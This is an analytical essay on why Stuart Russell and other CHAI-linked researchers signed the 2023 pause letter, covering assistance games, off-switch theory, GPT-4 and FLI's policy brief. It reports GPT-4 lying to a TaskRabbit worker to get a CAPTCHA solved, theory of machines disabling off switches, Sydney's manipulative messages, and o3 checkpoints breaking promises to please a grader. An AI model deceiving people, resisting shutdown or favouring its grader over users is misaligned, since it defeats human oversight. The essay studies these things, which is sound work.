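# Why human-compatible AI researchers signed the 2023 pause letter

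## The letter, the researchers and their theory of safe machines

The pause letter is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) about the training of very large AI systems. FLI, a non-profit that works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, dated the letter 22 March 2023. About a week earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4, a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a neural network that learns from text to predict the next word and is usually trained further to follow instructions. The letter became public on 29 March with more than 1,100 signatures, according to Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The count on FLI's page has since reached 31,810.

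The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published two days later, explained that the pause would not affect AI research in general or the use of systems already on the market, and that very few organisations could train models that large.

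### The signatories from CHAI and its circle

Stuart Russell was one of the first signatories listed. He is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. FLI's staff had consulted him on the letter's text. In 2016 Russell and several colleagues founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, whose researchers study how to build machines that are uncertain about what people want.

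Others from the centre signed too. Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog's copy of FLI's list from March 2023, includes Mark Nitzberg, CHAI's executive director, and Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who also appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People*. Bart Selman of Cornell University also signed. The host of the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* introduced him as a co-founder of CHAI. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who signed as director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto, has the least certain tie to CHAI. Early copies of the list need some care because people had maliciously added false names before publication. FLI then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top.

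Russell is the one who explained his reasons at length, beginning with an article in *The Guardian* on 2 April 2023. *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, is about that article. A signature shows that someone agreed with the letter's request, but not why, and FLI conceded that not all of its signatories agreed with it on everything. Russell's theory is therefore good evidence of why he signed, but his colleagues' reasons can only be inferred from it.

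### A fixed objective and a stronger machine

That theory begins with a complaint about how AI researchers define their goal. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) called the usual approach, in which people define an objective and engineers build a machine that is good at achieving it, the "standard model". A route planner finds the path that minimises a quantity such as distance or travel time. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, finds the behaviour with the highest expected total reward. Control theorists, statisticians and economists work in much the same way.

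The hard part is writing the objective down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example about a vacuum robot. If the engineer rewards the robot each time it cleans up dirt, which sounds reasonable, the robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. King Midas made the same kind of mistake when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.

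Such a mistake usually does little harm while the machine is weak. In a February 2020 interview with the Carnegie Council, Russell observed that chess programs never try to bribe the referee or hypnotise the opponent, because they are not clever enough. The objective "win the game" permits both, but it does no harm because the program can only choose among legal moves on a board. If an engineer gave the same objective to a more capable machine that could also send messages, spend money, or write and run code, the machine could find the same mistake and exploit it.

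Capability also affects whether people can correct the mistake afterwards. A machine with a fixed objective will usually fail to achieve it if someone switches the machine off, so it has a reason to prevent that, whatever the objective. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument applies even to a machine without a survival instinct or consciousness. In Russell's view, a highly competent machine and people who cannot state their preferences completely and correctly are enough to cause a catastrophe. Other researchers disagreed, arguing that a machine will resist shutdown only if somebody programs it to preserve itself.

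### Preference uncertainty and the assistance game

Russell proposed instead that the machine pursue human preferences without being told what they are. In this design, which may be called preference uncertainty, the machine starts with a probability distribution over what the person might want and treats human behaviour as evidence, including choices, commands, requests and failures to act.

Russell argues that a machine's uncertainty about its reward function matters when further evidence can arrive while the machine is running. Asking or waiting may then be the best plan, because the answer could change which action is best. He is replying to a well-known argument that the uncertainty should change nothing, since a machine unsure which of two reward functions is correct can maximise their average and will then behave exactly like a machine with one fixed objective. That argument assumes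 the machine has no prospect of finding out which function is correct. In Russell's account, the flow of information from person to machine during operation is the main difference between the two models.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, with Russell among them, turned the idea into a formal model. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers now usually call it the assistance game. The players are a human and a robot, and the game consists of the following:

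- a set of states of the world, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state once both have acted;
- a set of possible human preferences, each written as a value of a parameter θ, and a reward function that assigns a number to every combination of state, human action, robot action and θ;
- a prior probability distribution over the starting state and θ, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards.

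θ is set at random at the start, and the human sees it but the robot does not. In every round, both players observe the state, act, see what the other did, and receive the human's reward. They have no conflict of interest, since the robot only lacks information it needs. The robot also does not adopt human wants as its own. If it notices that a person wants coffee in the morning, it should help with the coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee itself.

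The human and the robot share the same reward, so the human has a reason to teach the robot. The 2016 paper illustrates this with office supplies. The human first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose a person's θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. If this person ignored the robot, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each would be worth only 1.00. A robot that began with every value of θ equally likely could then conclude only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate would be 0.75, and it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the person. If the person instead makes one of each, and the robot reads this as a sign of near indifference, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on their own two items but gains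 3.2 on the robot's.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that performing a task as an expert would in isolation is often a poor way to teach it. A machine that assumes all human behaviour is expert performance will therefore misinterpret people who are trying to help it. They also proved that the robot can play optimally using only the current state and its current belief about θ. This makes the game much easier to solve than most problems with hidden information, although it can still be very hard.

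### The off-switch game

The same four researchers then applied the model to the dispute about shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which a robot is considering a single action but does not know the action's value to the human. The robot can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0. Or it can defer to the human by announcing the action and waiting while the human either lets it proceed or switches it off.

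Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −15 with probability 0.3. If the human always judges correctly, the three options have these expected values:

- acting at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot aims at the human's benefit, so it leaves the switch working. Deferring to the human has an expected value 4.5 higher than acting at once, which is the expected harm that the human's veto prevents (0.3 × 15). Under the paper's main theorem, the incentive to defer is always the smaller of the expected benefit from the cases in which the action is good (here 7) and the expected harm from the cases in which it is bad (here 4.5). Neither can be negative, so deferring to a rational human is never worse than the best alternative, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives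 some probability to both kinds of case.

People make mistakes. If the human errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth 7(1 − e) − 4.5e, or 7 − 11.5e, which exceeds the 2.5 from acting as long as e is below about 39%. If the human decides by tossing a coin (e = 0.5), deferring is worth 1.25, half as much as acting, because the robot learns nothing about what the human wants from a press of the off switch.

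The tolerance for error shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident. The figures below use the same payoffs of +10 and −15.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a faultless human | Gain from deferring | Human error rate at which the gain vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.5 | 7 | 4.5 | 39% |
| 0.90 | 7.5 | 9 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 9.75 | 9.9 | 0.15 | 1.5% |
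| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

In the bottom row, the robot is certain of the value, so it gains nothing by deferring. It is indifferent between deferring and going ahead if the human never errs, and does better by going ahead if the human errs even occasionally. This is the standard model, which is the special case of the new model with zero uncertainty.

The constant error rate is a simplification, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made a different one, assuming that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg and colleagues, 2017) later extended the analysis to any pattern of human error and any belief the robot might hold.

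The researchers did not want machines to defer to people in every case. The original paper gives the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool on its own. It would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch, because the car knows well enough what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving. A robot designed to be less certain than the evidence warrants is also easy to correct but less useful, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

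### What the result takes for granted

The theorem applies to a machine that maximises expected utility, is certain that it will revise its beliefs by the rules of probability, and learns from the human's response what the human really prefers. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argued that real machines may not meet any of these conditions.

The condition about human responses is the easiest to test with numbers. In Neth's example, an AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. It believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure she would approve. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, which is slightly more, consistent with the theorem. If Alice's answer has a small probability ε of being misleading, because the assistant mishears her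 or because she is lying or deceiving herself, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. When ε is above roughly 1.2%, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

Arguably, a machine with good grounds for confidence should sometimes overrule a confused person, as the toddler's car does. Neth accepts that such a machine acts rationally by its own standards, but objects that this defeats the purpose of the approach. Making the machine uncertain about people's preferences was supposed to spare designers from writing down the correct objective. If signals can mislead, whether the machine defers depends on its prior, meaning its starting beliefs about what people want, and a correct prior is presumably as hard to write down as a correct objective. The machine's willingness to listen does not help much either. With an error rate of 2%, the assistant loses nothing by hearing Alice's answer, because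 it will book the hotel whatever she says.

This is a serious objection, and a version of it is older than the pause letter. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed cases in which a programmer's errors in the machine's model of human rewards remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey wanted safety guarantees that depend on less than an entire prior being right, for instance on one small module that engineers can verify.

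Researchers at CHAI have since found another gap themselves. The original game assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, drops this assumption and shows that a machine may act without consulting even a perfectly rational human. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the assistant can see whether the code suits the old or the new version of the operating system, and only the user knows which version is installed. New code crashes the old system, which scores −5, while old code merely fails on the new system, which scores −1. When code and system match, the score is 3 on the old version and 5 on the new. If all four combinations are equally likely, the two average at most 1 when the assistant always asks, but 1.75 when it asks about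 new code and runs old code immediately. More surprisingly, giving the human more information sometimes leads the machine to defer less.

These objections leave only a tendency. A machine that is uncertain about preferences has a reason to accept correction from someone who knows better, and it loses that reason once it is certain. A guarantee would need much more, including some assurance that the machine is the sort of agent the theorem describes. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the network design LLMs are built on, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility.

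### From the theory to policy

Before anyone proposed a pause, Russell wrote in *If We Succeed* that researchers first had to agree on "design templates" for provably beneficial AI, so that policymakers would have something concrete to base rules on. He thought industry would have good economic reasons to accept strict standards early, because one bad failure damages every company in a sector, and he pointed to the machine-checkable standards that already apply to phone apps. He was less hopeful about enforcement, because somebody might deploy an unsafe design on purpose, and past efforts to fight malware did little to reassure him.

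The templates were a long way off. Each branch of AI, from search to planning, would need rebuilding without the assumption of a known objective. People also act against their own preferences, and a machine that assumed a chess player's blunder was intentional would conclude that the player wanted to lose. A single machine may affect many people who want different things. Preferences also change over time, and a machine could gradually mould them into something easier to satisfy, even if it always allowed people to switch it off. In 2022 Russell seems to have expected to have time for this work. He wrote that general-purpose AI still needed conceptual breakthroughs, and that it was too optimistic to think more data and computing power would be enough. The essay does not call for a pause, and it describes the momentum of the field as apparently unstoppable.

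Even so, the theory already contained a test for when to go ahead. If a wrong objective does little harm in a weak machine and great harm in a strong one, then today's system behaving well is poor evidence of how a more capable successor built on the same plan will behave. The pause letter, which cites Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), fits this reasoning closely when it says that developers should build powerful systems only if they have well-justified confidence in the effects, and that larger possible effects require stronger confidence. On Russell's account, a good record in use supplies only a small part of that confidence. The rest has to come from how engineers built the system, especially whether they can show that it will keep accepting correction as it becomes more capable.

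## What GPT-4 changed: the reasons concerning the technology

Engineers could offer very little of that confidence for the LLMs that reached the public between November 2022 and March 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot running on a model called GPT-3.5, in November 2022, and the clearly stronger GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 86.4% on a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, where GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. On a test of writing short programs, GPT-4 scored 67% and GPT-3.5 scored 48%. GPT-4's performance was uneven, however. It scored at about the 90th percentile on the US bar exam but in the bottom fifth on a mathematics contest for American school pupils.

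Microsoft had already added a chatbot to its Bing search engine that ran on an early version of GPT-4. On 16 February 2023, the journalist Kevin Roose published a long conversation with the chatbot, which called itself Sydney, in *The New York Times*. Sydney wrote that it loved Roose, that he did not love his wife, and that he should leave her. Roose tried to change the subject, including to programming languages and garden rakes, but Sydney went back to declaring its love. Microsoft responded by limiting each conversation to five prompts, after which the chatbot restarted with no memory of it.

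In March, researchers at Microsoft published the paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". Lead author Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues had tested GPT-4 while it was still in development, according to Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*. They reported that it could solve new and difficult problems in fields including mathematics, coding, medicine and law without special prompting, and they also described its limitations. Russell told CNN in May 2023 that he had been mostly sceptical of LLMs as a route to real intelligence, but he called the paper's claim "a pretty shocking development". He gave it weight because the researchers included two members of the US National Academies and had spent more time with GPT-4 than almost anyone else.

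### Russell's argument

Russell explained his reasons in the *Guardian* article, a lecture at Berkeley, several interviews and two written submissions to the US Senate. He did not set them out as a single numbered argument, but together they amount to this:

1. People need to keep power, permanently, over machines that will become more capable than they are.
2. Nobody knows how GPT-4 works internally, or whether it has goals of its own.
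3. People pursue goals when they write, so a model that learns to imitate their writing may acquire similar goals.
4. LLMs are bad at long-term planning, but many researchers are trying to fix this and may succeed.
5. It is therefore irresponsible to go on to more capable systems without good grounds for thinking that people can control them.

All of these texts date from after he signed. The points about goals and imitation appeared within a week of the letter's publication, so they were probably among his reasons for signing. The fullest account of the planning problem is in his July 2023 testimony, which may partly reflect what he learned after signing.

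In an interview for the World Economic Forum's podcast *Radio Davos*, Russell argued that systems more capable than people in every relevant way would, in a real sense, be more powerful than people, who would then have to keep power over them forever. He compared building such systems without knowing how to control them to generating nuclear power from uncontained explosions because nobody had worked out how to build a reactor. This is a claim about future machines, and someone who thinks they are a century away can accept it without wanting a pause. The case for a pause therefore also needs a link between this claim and the systems that might follow GPT-4.

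### A model nobody could explain

Russell asked Bubeck whether GPT-4 had developed internal goals and was pursuing them. Russell reported in the *Guardian* article that Bubeck replied, "We have no idea."

The ignorance comes from how developers make these models. Russell told CNN to imagine a chain-link fence covering 500 square miles, with about a trillion links. Training repeatedly adjusts the strength of each link until the network is good at predicting the next word. Engineers choose this procedure and can inspect every link afterwards, but they do not design the resulting mechanism. Publishing the trillion link strengths would not help, because the developers themselves cannot interpret them. Russell (2023) added in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* that researchers had tried to understand the inner workings of LLMs and had already written hundreds of papers about them.

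Russell argued that researchers need to understand how an AI system works even when it performs well in tests, because good test results can mislead. Members of his research group had studied Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. They found that an average player could beat such a program with an unusual but legal style of play that would not trouble a human opponent. Earlier games had not exposed this weakness because nobody had tried that style against the programs.

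Bubeck's answer is evidence that one of the best-informed outsiders could not rule out that GPT-4 had goals. To support the further claim that it did have them, Russell needed an argument about how goals might get into the model.

### How imitation could produce goals

In the standard model, an engineer writes down the objective. Russell argued that training could give an LLM aims that nobody wrote into it, such as "win the election" or "find a spouse." He made this argument at greatest length in his Senate testimony, which also appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023).

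Training an LLM is a kind of imitation learning, in which one system learns to copy the behaviour of another intelligent system. People chose the words in the training text to serve larger aims. A politician writes a speech to win office, a journalist wants to hold the reader's attention, and somebody in a chat room may be trying to talk a stranger into a date. A network with the same aims would be good at producing the same words, so training that selects for good imitation might well produce a network with those aims.

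Russell compared these aims to languages. A model trained on text in many languages develops a separate mode for each, and he expected models to develop goal-seeking modes in a similar way. Something in the conversation activates a mode, and the model then tends to choose words that advance the goal. The modes can conflict, because millions of people wrote the training text for different purposes. The same model might try to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

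After this phase, developers train the model further on human ratings of its answers, which Russell likened to telling a dog "bad dog" and hoping for the best. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on a set of multiple-choice exams before this training and 74.0% after it, which suggests that the ratings do little to change what a model can do. The exams did not measure goals, so the ratings could still have changed those, but Russell complained that nobody could check.

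In *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, his Berkeley lecture of 5 April 2023, Russell argued that a model that absorbs human goals by learning to imitate people is not necessarily aligned with them. Some goals are common, meaning that everyone is happy if anyone achieves them, such as mitigating climate change. But people also have many indexical goals, which refer to whoever holds them. Examples are wanting a morning coffee and wanting to rule the universe, and in the second case it matters a great deal whether a person or a machine succeeds.

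The theory of the assistance game made Russell more worried about LLMs than he might otherwise have been. The robot in that game uses human behaviour as evidence of what people want, whereas an LLM learns to imitate it. Training an LLM to predict the next word also doesn't give it the robot's reason to leave its off switch working. According to CITRIS's *Research Exchange lectures explore the future of AI*, the lecture's message was that both how companies develop AI and how nations regulate it needed rethinking.

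*Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), submitted to a Senate forum that December, describes the situation with LLMs as worse than the King Midas problem. The designer of a fixed-objective machine may have chosen the wrong objective, but can at least read it. With an LLM, people do not know what the objectives are or when a conversation might activate them.

### A goal or a role

This argument is weakest where it moves from imitating goal-directed writing to having the goal. To predict a campaign speech well, a network probably has to represent the candidate's aim in some form. But a novelist represents a murderer's aims to write the murderer's lines without wanting anybody dead. On this reading, an LLM continues a text as a certain character would, without wanting the character to succeed.

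The Sydney conversation fits both readings. Russell thought the natural explanation was that something Roose wrote had activated a goal, though he conceded to the World Economic Forum that there could be other explanations. He also recalled that Roose had asked the chatbot to give free rein to its dark side and disregard its guardrails. That is close to asking it to play a character, and LLMs learn from text that includes plenty of stories about machines with a dark side. Russell was struck by how the chatbot kept returning to its subject, but an obsessive character would do the same. If anything, the repetition counts slightly against a goal, because an agent trying to win Roose over would have had good reason to change tactics after pages of declarations had failed.

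Russell's word "mode" brings the two readings closer together, because a mode that a conversation switches on, and that vanishes when the memory is wiped, is a lot like a role. But the readings still predict different behaviour. Suppose a chatbot is arguing for a cause and learns that the user distrusts passionate appeals but would be swayed by a dull table of figures. It would produce the table if it chooses its words for their effect, but carry on appealing if it is playing a passionate advocate. To tell which reading is right, researchers have to change the model's predictions about the consequences of its actions and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly, which they can't do with a single transcript.

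Once a model can act, the distinction between playing a role and having a goal that came from training matters less for the immediate harm than for the remedy. A model playing a fraudster can defraud someone if it has a working email account. But a developer could remove a role by changing the prompt, whereas a trained goal might survive the change and show up elsewhere.

### The CAPTCHA episode

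Russell's other main example comes from the system card, a document about safety testing that OpenAI included in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. OpenAI had given early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, to test whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself to new servers. ARC placed GPT-4 in a simple program that let it run code, write out its reasoning and delegate work to copies of itself.

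In one test, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, apparently joking, whether it was a robot. The model, which had been set up to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker sent the answer.

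The evaluators, ARC Evals, later published a fuller log, *The TaskRabbit example*, which shows how much help the model had. According to the prompt, the model could not solve CAPTCHAs, wanted to use 2Captcha, a paid solving service, and had the task of hiring a human to open an account there. The prompt also supplied a TaskRabbit account, a fake name and a debit card with a balance of $250. The model had no browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand, generously interpreting the unclear ones, and typed back what was on the screen.

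The worker opened the account without asking any awkward questions. When a CAPTCHA blocked the login, the model planned to pass the puzzle to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced this plan with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one and asked the question about robots only after the website presented another. Nobody had told the model to lie. By the time the model returned with the second answer, the CAPTCHA had timed out, and the researcher ended the test. ARC judged the versions it tried to be ineffective at replicating themselves, but the tests were preliminary, the models had not been fine-tuned for the task, and the version OpenAI released was more capable in some relevant ways.

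Russell told a more dramatic version on *Radio Davos*, in which someone asked GPT-4 how it would get into a system protected by a CAPTCHA. It worked out that it could pay a person on TaskRabbit and use the answer to log in, and when asked later, it confessed to deliberate deception. In fact, the researchers supplied the plan to hire someone, and the model never got in. The log also contains no later questioning. The closest thing to a confession is the reasoning the model wrote before it answered the worker. Russell was talking informally, but his departures from the log all make GPT-4 look more resourceful than it was.

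The model did lie, and the lie matters most for his argument. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) largely agrees, saying that people had heavily engineered the handoff to the worker but that the lie was "the model's choice". The role-playing reading is still somewhat plausible, because the prompt had already given the model a false human name to use. The prompt also supplied the goal. The episode is therefore a good illustration of Russell's older concern that a machine may find harmful ways to achieve an objective people have given it, but weak evidence that imitation gives models goals of their own.

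### Why a sceptic about scaling wanted a pause

Russell did not expect GPT-4 itself to escape control. He told the World Economic Forum that he was "not too concerned at the moment about GPT-4 going rogue", because language models seemed to find long-term planning hard. He did not think that making them bigger would fix this, and he gave technical reasons in the Senate testimony:

- An LLM processed its input through a fixed number of layers before producing output, so it could not deliberate for longer over a harder problem.
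- It had no memory apart from the text in its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once.
- It had seen millions of sums and many explanations of addition, yet still could not reliably add long numbers.
- It contradicted itself on simple facts, which suggested that it was not consulting a consistent internal model of the world. ChatGPT once stated that an elephant is bigger than a cat and then that neither is bigger than the other.

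Developers were also reportedly running out of high-quality text. Russell thought AGI still required conceptual breakthroughs, including a consistent world model, a way to build cumulatively on earlier discoveries, and a way to plan over long periods. He considered LLMs "probably a piece of the AGI puzzle", but one whose shape nobody knew.

Despite these views, he asked laboratories to stop training larger models, partly because he did not trust anyone's estimate of how far LLMs had come, including his own. Fluent prose makes it very hard to judge how much intelligence lies behind it. A page torn from a book contains intelligent sentences without being intelligent, and he could not say where GPT-4 stood between that page and a person.

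Russell also expected other people to supply the missing pieces. A project called Auto-GPT had already turned GPT-4 into a program that could carry out multi-step tasks without waiting for human input. Google was trying to combine LLMs with reinforcement learning, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said his company was working on the missing abilities of planning, reasoning and memory. Russell liked to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933, and that Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. The story shows that confident experts can be wrong about timing, but not how likely they are to be wrong in a particular case. Russell used it to argue that preparing too early does much less harm than preparing too late.

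This reasoning does not fully match the letter's request. The letter asked for a pause in training stronger models, whereas Russell expected much of the danger to come from new ways of combining LLMs with other components. Developers could have kept building agents like Auto-GPT on GPT-4 throughout the pause. They would not have had a stronger model to build on, however, which is probably why Russell could support the pause while doubting that scale alone was enough.

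The match is worse for misuse, the danger he considered nearer. On *Radio Davos* he described a system that reads a person's social media posts and writes an article designed to make that person less supportive of Ukraine. He said it could do this for a million people before lunch and, if it worked on 10% of them, its operator could send it to 50 million in the afternoon. OpenAI's testers had found that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor, so the example was plausible. But the pause would have left GPT-4 on the market. Misuse was a good reason for regulation, but it supported a pause only to the extent that a stronger model would make the problem worse.

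### Planning and goals since 2023

The claim that planning ability might follow has held up best. The evaluation group METR, which grew out of ARC's testing team, measures the length of the programming tasks that a model can complete about half the time, counted in the time that people need for them. The newsletter Understanding AI gives these estimates:

| Model | Released | Length of task for a human programmer |
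|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

That is a 180-fold increase over GPT-4 in just under three years. OpenAI's o1 was its first "reasoning model", a model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. This gets round the limit that Russell described in 2023, because a model that does a fixed amount of computation for each word can do more in total by writing more words. His list of weaknesses is therefore out of date on planning, but he was correct that researchers would find ways around them. Developers also changed the training method, so the gains do not show whether scale alone would have been enough. METR's figures concern programming, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a model could plan to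 evade human control.

The new training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, with an automated grader scoring the model's attempts at a task. It also offers a way to investigate what a model is pursuing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models learn to do what their developers intend or whatever they believe the grader rewards. The Sydney transcript could not replace this kind of experiment. The two behaviours look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

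Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced the same coding task, which they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers used fine-tuning instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognise the test.

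A version of the model from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Role-playing prompted by the documents doesn't easily explain why the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, because both versions had read the same kind of documents. Something about how the model used its beliefs had changed during training. In a separate set of 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader against users and developers, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

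This supports Russell's general worry that training can give a model aims its developers did not choose, but it gives less support to his account of where those aims come from. He expected models to pick up human aims, such as power or marriage, by imitating human writing. Højmark and colleagues found a growing tendency to please the grader, which came from reinforcement learning and does not obviously imitate a human aim. In that respect the newer systems look more like the fixed-objective machines of his earlier theory than the imitators he described in 2023. The researchers also treat reward-seeking as something a model may do on some kinds of task and not others, which is close to Russell's idea of modes.

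Researchers can now test a model for some goals, so Bubeck's "We have no idea" is no longer quite the right answer. If they can guess what a model might be pursuing and can get access to its training versions, they can change its beliefs and measure the effect without understanding the network. They still have to guess correctly, and if they find a wrong aim, it may be hard to fix. The usual remedy is to train the model on more varied cases where that aim leads to bad scores. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may fail with a model that seeks the grader's approval, because if it predicts the grader correctly it will score well on the new cases too.

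## The pause as time to write and meet safety standards

The case for a pause depends on what laboratories and governments would do during it, because stopping a training run does not make the next model easier to control. The pause letter lists many tasks for both.

### How FLI wrote and released the letter

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter. According to FLI, they consulted experts including Russell and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, as well as the heads of several AI non-profits. The other signatories first saw the letter when FLI asked them to sign it. Russell told CNN in May 2023 that he "wasn't involved in writing" it. Both accounts can be true if he only commented on a draft, in which case it would be unfair to hold him to every phrase.

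Someone shared the letter on social media before FLI's press embargo ended, which gave people the chance to add false names. Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Bill Gates both appeared at the top of the list, so Altman seemed to be asking his own company to stop. Anthony Aguirre, a senior officer of FLI, confirmed that both signatures were fake and said that FLI had removed them. Altman's name came back after the embargo ended, and FLI stopped displaying new signatures until its checks could catch up. The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* reported that other false entries included the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun publicly opposed the letter.

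### What laboratories and governments were to do

The Future of Life Institute started from a recent statement by OpenAI that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their training compute. The institute quoted this and added, "We agree. That point is now."

During the pause, laboratories were to put the shared safety protocols into practice as well as write them, while outside experts audited the work. Researchers would concentrate on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable, robust and loyal. Developers were also to help policymakers set up, at a minimum:

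- regulators dedicated to AI;
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
- watermarks and records of origin, to identify synthetic content and trace leaked models;
- auditing and certification;
- legal liability for harm that AI causes;
- public funding for technical safety research;
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy.

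FLI did not specify which of these had to exist before training could resume. It was much stricter about the protocols, which were to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

The phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" comes from criminal trials, where it describes how certain a jury must be before it convicts. FLI cited as legal precedent the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, which require that AI systems "function appropriately and do not pose unreasonable safety risk". The OECD wording limits how much risk is acceptable, whereas the letter's phrase concerns how sure someone must be that a system stays within a limit, which the letter does not specify.

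The missing limit on harm would affect the amount of testing far more than the required degree of certainty would. Suppose the limit were one serious harm per 1,000 uses, and auditors tested a system on randomly chosen uses. A system at the limit would get through 3,000 tests without a serious harm only about 5% of the time, so a clean record would be fairly good evidence that the system was below the limit. Requiring 99% confidence instead of 95% would raise the number of tests to about 4,600. Tightening the limit to one harm per million uses would raise it to about 3 million, even at 95% confidence, and a chatbot that answered 100 million requests a day could still cause up to 100 serious harms daily. Random tests would also miss weaknesses that appear only when someone looks for them, like the one researchers found in the Go programs.

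### FLI's brief for policymakers

The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief dated 12 April, turned most of the governance list into seven recommendations:

1. Accredited outside auditors should certify high-risk systems before release. This would apply to general-purpose models, models that needed a great deal of computing power to train, and systems likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. To get a certificate, the developer would have to demonstrate that it had taken suitable measures against the risks and disclose those that remained. FLI complained that the voluntary US framework let organisations simply accept risks they were creating for society.
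2. Governments should make access to large amounts of specialised computing power conditional on a risk assessment. They would monitor data centres, while chip suppliers and cloud companies would check who their customers were. Firmware in the chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs.
3. Each country should have an AI agency that can decide which systems to supervise, demand impact assessments and act on the results. FLI took this plan from the economist Anton Korinek and added that agencies should require records of AI accidents.
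4. Developers of general-purpose AI should be strictly liable for harm, which means that a victim need not prove negligence. If a developer had authorised another company to deploy the system, both would be liable, and the victim could claim the full damages from either.
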